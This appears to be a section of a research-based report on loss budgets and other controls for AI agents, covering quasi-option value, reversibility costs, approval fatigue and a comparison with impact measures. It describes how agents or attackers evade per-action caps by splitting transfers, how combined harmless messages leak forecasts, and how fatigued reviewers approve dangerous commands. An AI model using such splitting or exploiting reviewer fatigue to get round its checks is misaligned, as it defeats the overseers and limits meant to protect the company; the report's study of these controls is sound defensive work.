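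Recovery rates can fall when many agents need to reverse their actions at the same time. One cancelled order may cost a supplier little, but 50 cancellations in one afternoon could leave it unable to resell the goods. At a recovery rate of 25%, a $15,000 order loses $11,250, which is more than the $7,800 charged to the budget. Raising the charges once the alert began helped only if the software reacted almost immediately. With a five-step delay, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and with a ten-step delay, the higher charges made no difference.

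When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set the charges at four times the correct level, the agents could carry out only 5% of the proposed orders by value. Staff would soon complain about that, whereas nobody notices charges that are too low until losses occur. It therefore makes sense to start with high charges and lower them as evidence comes in.

A quantile can also miss rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95% quantile is zero, so an agent could take it any number of times without using any budget, even though each attempt loses an average of $40,000. One alternative is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which here is $800,000. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose the quantile because operators know it and it takes little compute to simulate, and they note that their design would work with another measure.

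### Useful work that the budget blocks

When the budget equaled the company's limit, all the routine orders before the price alert went through, but only 14% of the orders during the alert did. The account was full after the alert, so routine orders failed until the budget renewed.

Letting a person approve up to 50 further actions in each period restored 93% of the later orders and added $75,000 of recorded risk. When one workflow misbehaved, the others completed 89% of their work if each workflow had its own budget, compared with 48% if they all shared one. An attacker who can't steal much could still stop a company's agents by using up a shared budget.

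The simulation counts the orders the budget blocked but doesn't measure whether they were worth placing. Buying before a price rise could be the right decision for many of the 50 agents. A limit on losses can't show whether it is, because the limit doesn't include what the company gains by acting or what it could learn by waiting.

### The value of waiting

In the 1970s, environmental economists studied whether to develop wild land when its future value was unknown. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) showed that an irreversible decision has a hidden cost if better information is coming, because it gives up the chance to act on that information. Arrow and Fisher called the value of that chance quasi-option value.

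Suppose a commitment will turn out to be worth either +20 or −8, with equal odds. Committing now is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × (−8) = 6. If the decision-maker can wait to learn the value and commit only if it is +20, the opportunity is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10. Committing now therefore gives up 4, before subtracting any loss from delay.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula. If B is the uncertain value of the commitment and doing nothing is worth zero, it becomes:

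quasi-option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the same formula, with the plan's value U in place of B, for a robot's incentive to leave its off switch alone. In both cases, the value comes from being able to find out whether a plan is bad while there is still time to drop it. An agent loses that value once it signs the contract or disables the switch. Fisher also shows that the formula is equivalent to one that investors use to value the right to postpone building a factory.

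Even when quasi-option value is positive, the agent should sometimes commit now. If delay reduces the payoff by 3, waiting is worth 7 and still beats committing now, but if delay reduces it by 5, committing now is better. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility should "reduce the benefits, which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

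For the purchasing agent, waiting could have meant holding the supply contract for a day while someone checked the instruction file. The price of the right contract was rising by about $500 a day. If the chance of a wrong file was 5%, the check would have saved an average of 0.05 × $15,000 = $750 in cancellation fees, more than the delay would have added to the price. If the chance was below about 3.3%, the agent should have signed at once. The company could estimate this chance from how often its earlier instruction files contained errors.

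Waiting helps only if it brings information. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Sometimes people can learn only by acting, as when an oil company has to drill a test well. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for acting now, but how much depends on how large a step is needed to learn. A purchasing agent that doesn't know whether a supplier is reliable could place a small trial order instead of signing a 12-month contract.

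Estimates of quasi-option value in real decisions vary widely. According to the OECD, a study of forests in Costa Rica found that quasi-option value mattered much less than working out what the forests were worth. In a small survey about water quality in an Iowa lake, by contrast, the cost of committing early was more than 75% of what people were willing to pay.

Adding quasi-option value to the charge for residual loss would count the same loss twice. In the example, a 95% quantile gives a charge of 8, and the quasi-option value of 4 comes from a 50% chance of that same loss. If the agent had nothing to learn by waiting, the quasi-option value would fall to zero, but the charge would still be 8. A company can use the charge to decide how much total risk its agents may take, and quasi-option value to decide whether a particular agent should act today.

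### The cost of getting back

Research on automated planning offers a way to calculate the charge for actions that the company can undo. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses "budget" to mean the cost of returning to the state before an action. The weak budget is the cost of the cheapest route back from the outcome that costs the most to reverse. The strong budget is the most that a guaranteed route back could cost.

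In their example, a shopping agent has an item in its cart and places an order. Every step costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel it, search for the item and put it back in the cart, which costs 3. If the order has shipped, the agent must return the item instead of cancelling the order, which brings the total to 12. The weak budget is therefore 12.

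No finite strong budget exists, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart. The agent then has to search again, and nothing limits how often this can happen. Adding the item in the first place has a strong budget of only 1. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could take actions with a small strong budget on its own and ask a person about the rest. A small weak budget isn't enough, because it shows only that the agent could recover within that budget.

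They tested the method on 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems.

| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed return at a limited cost | 383 |
| Guaranteed return, but no limit on the cost | 506 |
| Return possible, but the method found no guarantee | 11 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| Not classified | 813 |

A yes-or-no test of reversibility would treat the 383 and the 506 alike. But the proportions are weak evidence about real tools, because 504 of the 506 came from a single planning problem. The method also searches only some of the possible ways to reverse an action, so it may miss an easier one.

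This budget limits each action separately and doesn't keep a running total, but the two approaches are compatible. If an action has a strong budget of $40, and nobody else relies on the changed state in the meantime, $40 is a safe charge for it in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's accounts. The method can't price the loss from an action that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a false safety claim.

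### Harms without a common unit

A single total works only if the company can express every harm in the same unit. This is feasible for cancellation fees and refunds, but much harder for a leaked medical record or an injury to a reader. If all these harms count toward one limit, an agent that has spent little money can leak more records before reaching it.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separate budgets for such harms, although their simulation covered only money. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) similarly extends a reinforcement-learning budget by replacing its single balance with a list of balances. The manufacturer could allow its agents $50,000 of financial loss a month, 100 customer records without a backup and no unreviewed safety claims. An action would have to fit within every budget it affects.

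Separate budgets for money and injuries remove the need to put a price on injuries, but somebody still has to choose each limit. A limit of zero is a ban, and each extra budget is another one that can run out and stop the work.

### Splitting an action into smaller ones

An agent can get around a limit on single actions by splitting a large action into small ones. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, attackers divided a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the $50,000 cap. The checks on single actions blocked none of the pieces, but the budget stopped the transfers at a total of $459,000, however small the pieces were. Also limiting each agent's share of the budget reduced the total to $200,000.

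Adding up charges doesn't help if each action looks harmless on its own. Suppose an agent tells a supplier one week that a product will launch in May, and the next week that it needs 40,000 units. Either message might deserve a charge of zero, but together they reveal the company's sales forecast. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains that people who approve agents' actions may need information that isn't in the action they are judging. To catch such cases, the pricing service would have to consider what the agent has already done, as Cordon does when it checks a whole task before releasing anything.

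### Approval fatigue

Both budget proposals rely on a person to decide what happens when an agent reaches the limit, and people who approve many requests stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

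An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that includes this check, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. But reports from ordinary users also suggest that user review is unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request showed the command without explaining what it would do.

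A budget can reduce the number of approval requests. If the purchasing agent takes 400 actions in ten days and reaches its limit twice, staff make two decisions instead of 400. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) also treats human attention as a separate budget, alongside money and risk. If the company sets the risk budget too low, requests and careless approvals both become frequent again.

When an agent reaches its limit, its request for more budget should list what it has already spent and what it intends to do next. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. The difference suggests that people look harder at a plan, though some of the rejected plans were probably just poor rather than dangerous.

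A total limit is still necessary even with a good automated check. If a check misses 11% of dangerous commands and an agent attempts 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.89^20, or about 90%, assuming the misses are independent.

### Who sets the limit

Sahoo gives the decision to the operational commander, who knows the mission but may be under pressure to complete it. In a company, the manager who wants the orders placed has a similar reason to choose a high limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler leave the choice to an unspecified "budget authority" and warn that a business's tolerance for loss doesn't translate directly into a budget. In their simulation, a budget equal to the tolerance led to average losses of half that amount, while a budget twice as large led to losses above the tolerance in up to 33% of runs.

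Ordinary users may not be good at setting limits in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results from 113 participants, reporting that policies users wrote themselves blocked fewer excessive actions than either individual approval or automated review. People had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions that went ahead. Yan tested written rules, not numerical budgets, but both depend on foreseeing what an agent might do.

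A company that instead infers the limit from its staff's past decisions may set it too high. If staff approved 97% of requests, a limit based on those approvals would permit almost everything. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

The people who bear the loss may have no say. The manufacturer's accounts would include its cancellation fees, but not an injury to a reader of its product page, unless it expected to pay compensation. Regulators or insurers could require a company to charge its agents for harm to outsiders, as some governments make factories pay for pollution.

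### Budgets compared with impact measures

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler did not test their budget against an impact measure, so a comparison has to rely on how the two methods work and on separate experiments.

| | Impact measure | Irreversibility budget |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The agent's goal | Which actions the software lets through |
| Information needed | A baseline, a way to predict the agent's future options, and a penalty weight | A loss estimate for each type of action, a limit, and a record of every agent's actions |
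| Guarantee | No fixed limit on total harm | Total charges stay within the limit |
| Harms that nobody listed | Counts some of them, if they reduce the agent's options | Misses them, unless the software gives unknown actions a high charge |
| Typical failure | The agent does nothing, or avoids useful repairs | Losses exceed the limit unnoticed, or the software blocks useful work |

An impact measure requires less knowledge of particular harms than a budget does. Turner and colleagues' agent used random auxiliary goals and still avoided breaking things, whereas someone setting a budget must estimate the loss from each kind of action, such as signing a contract or deleting a record. But estimating losses is often easier than predicting the agent's future options, because contracts state their cancellation fees and companies know how many refunds they pay.

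The budget's guarantee is also easier to explain to overseers. It resembles Carey and Everitt's caution condition, except that the lowest acceptable level is a loss of B instead of zero. The caution condition averages gains and losses, while a budget counts only losses. Neither holds if the estimates behind it are wrong.

A budget can work with any model because it doesn't depend on the agent's training or goals. For the same reason, it doesn't motivate the agent to be careful. An agent with $40,000 left in its account has no reason to prefer a contract with free cancellation unless its overseers also reward it for spending less of the budget. An impact measure could give the agent that reason, while the budget limits the total it can spend.

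The purchasing agent's mistakes would have been hard to prevent with either method. A $20,000 budget would have allowed the $15,000 charge for the supply contract. The code change and the customer records would have carried almost no charge if backups existed. Publishing a product page would probably also have had a low charge, since most product pages are harmless. The budget would have stopped a second contract, but it could not have shown that the first was wrong.

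A budget can also block repairs. Refunds to the budget let an agent act again after it has compensated for a mistake, but the mistake may already have used it all up. Cancelling the supply contract and paying customers back are themselves hard to reverse, so the software might refuse them when the company needs them. Overseers should therefore set aside a separate budget for repairs before anything goes wrong.
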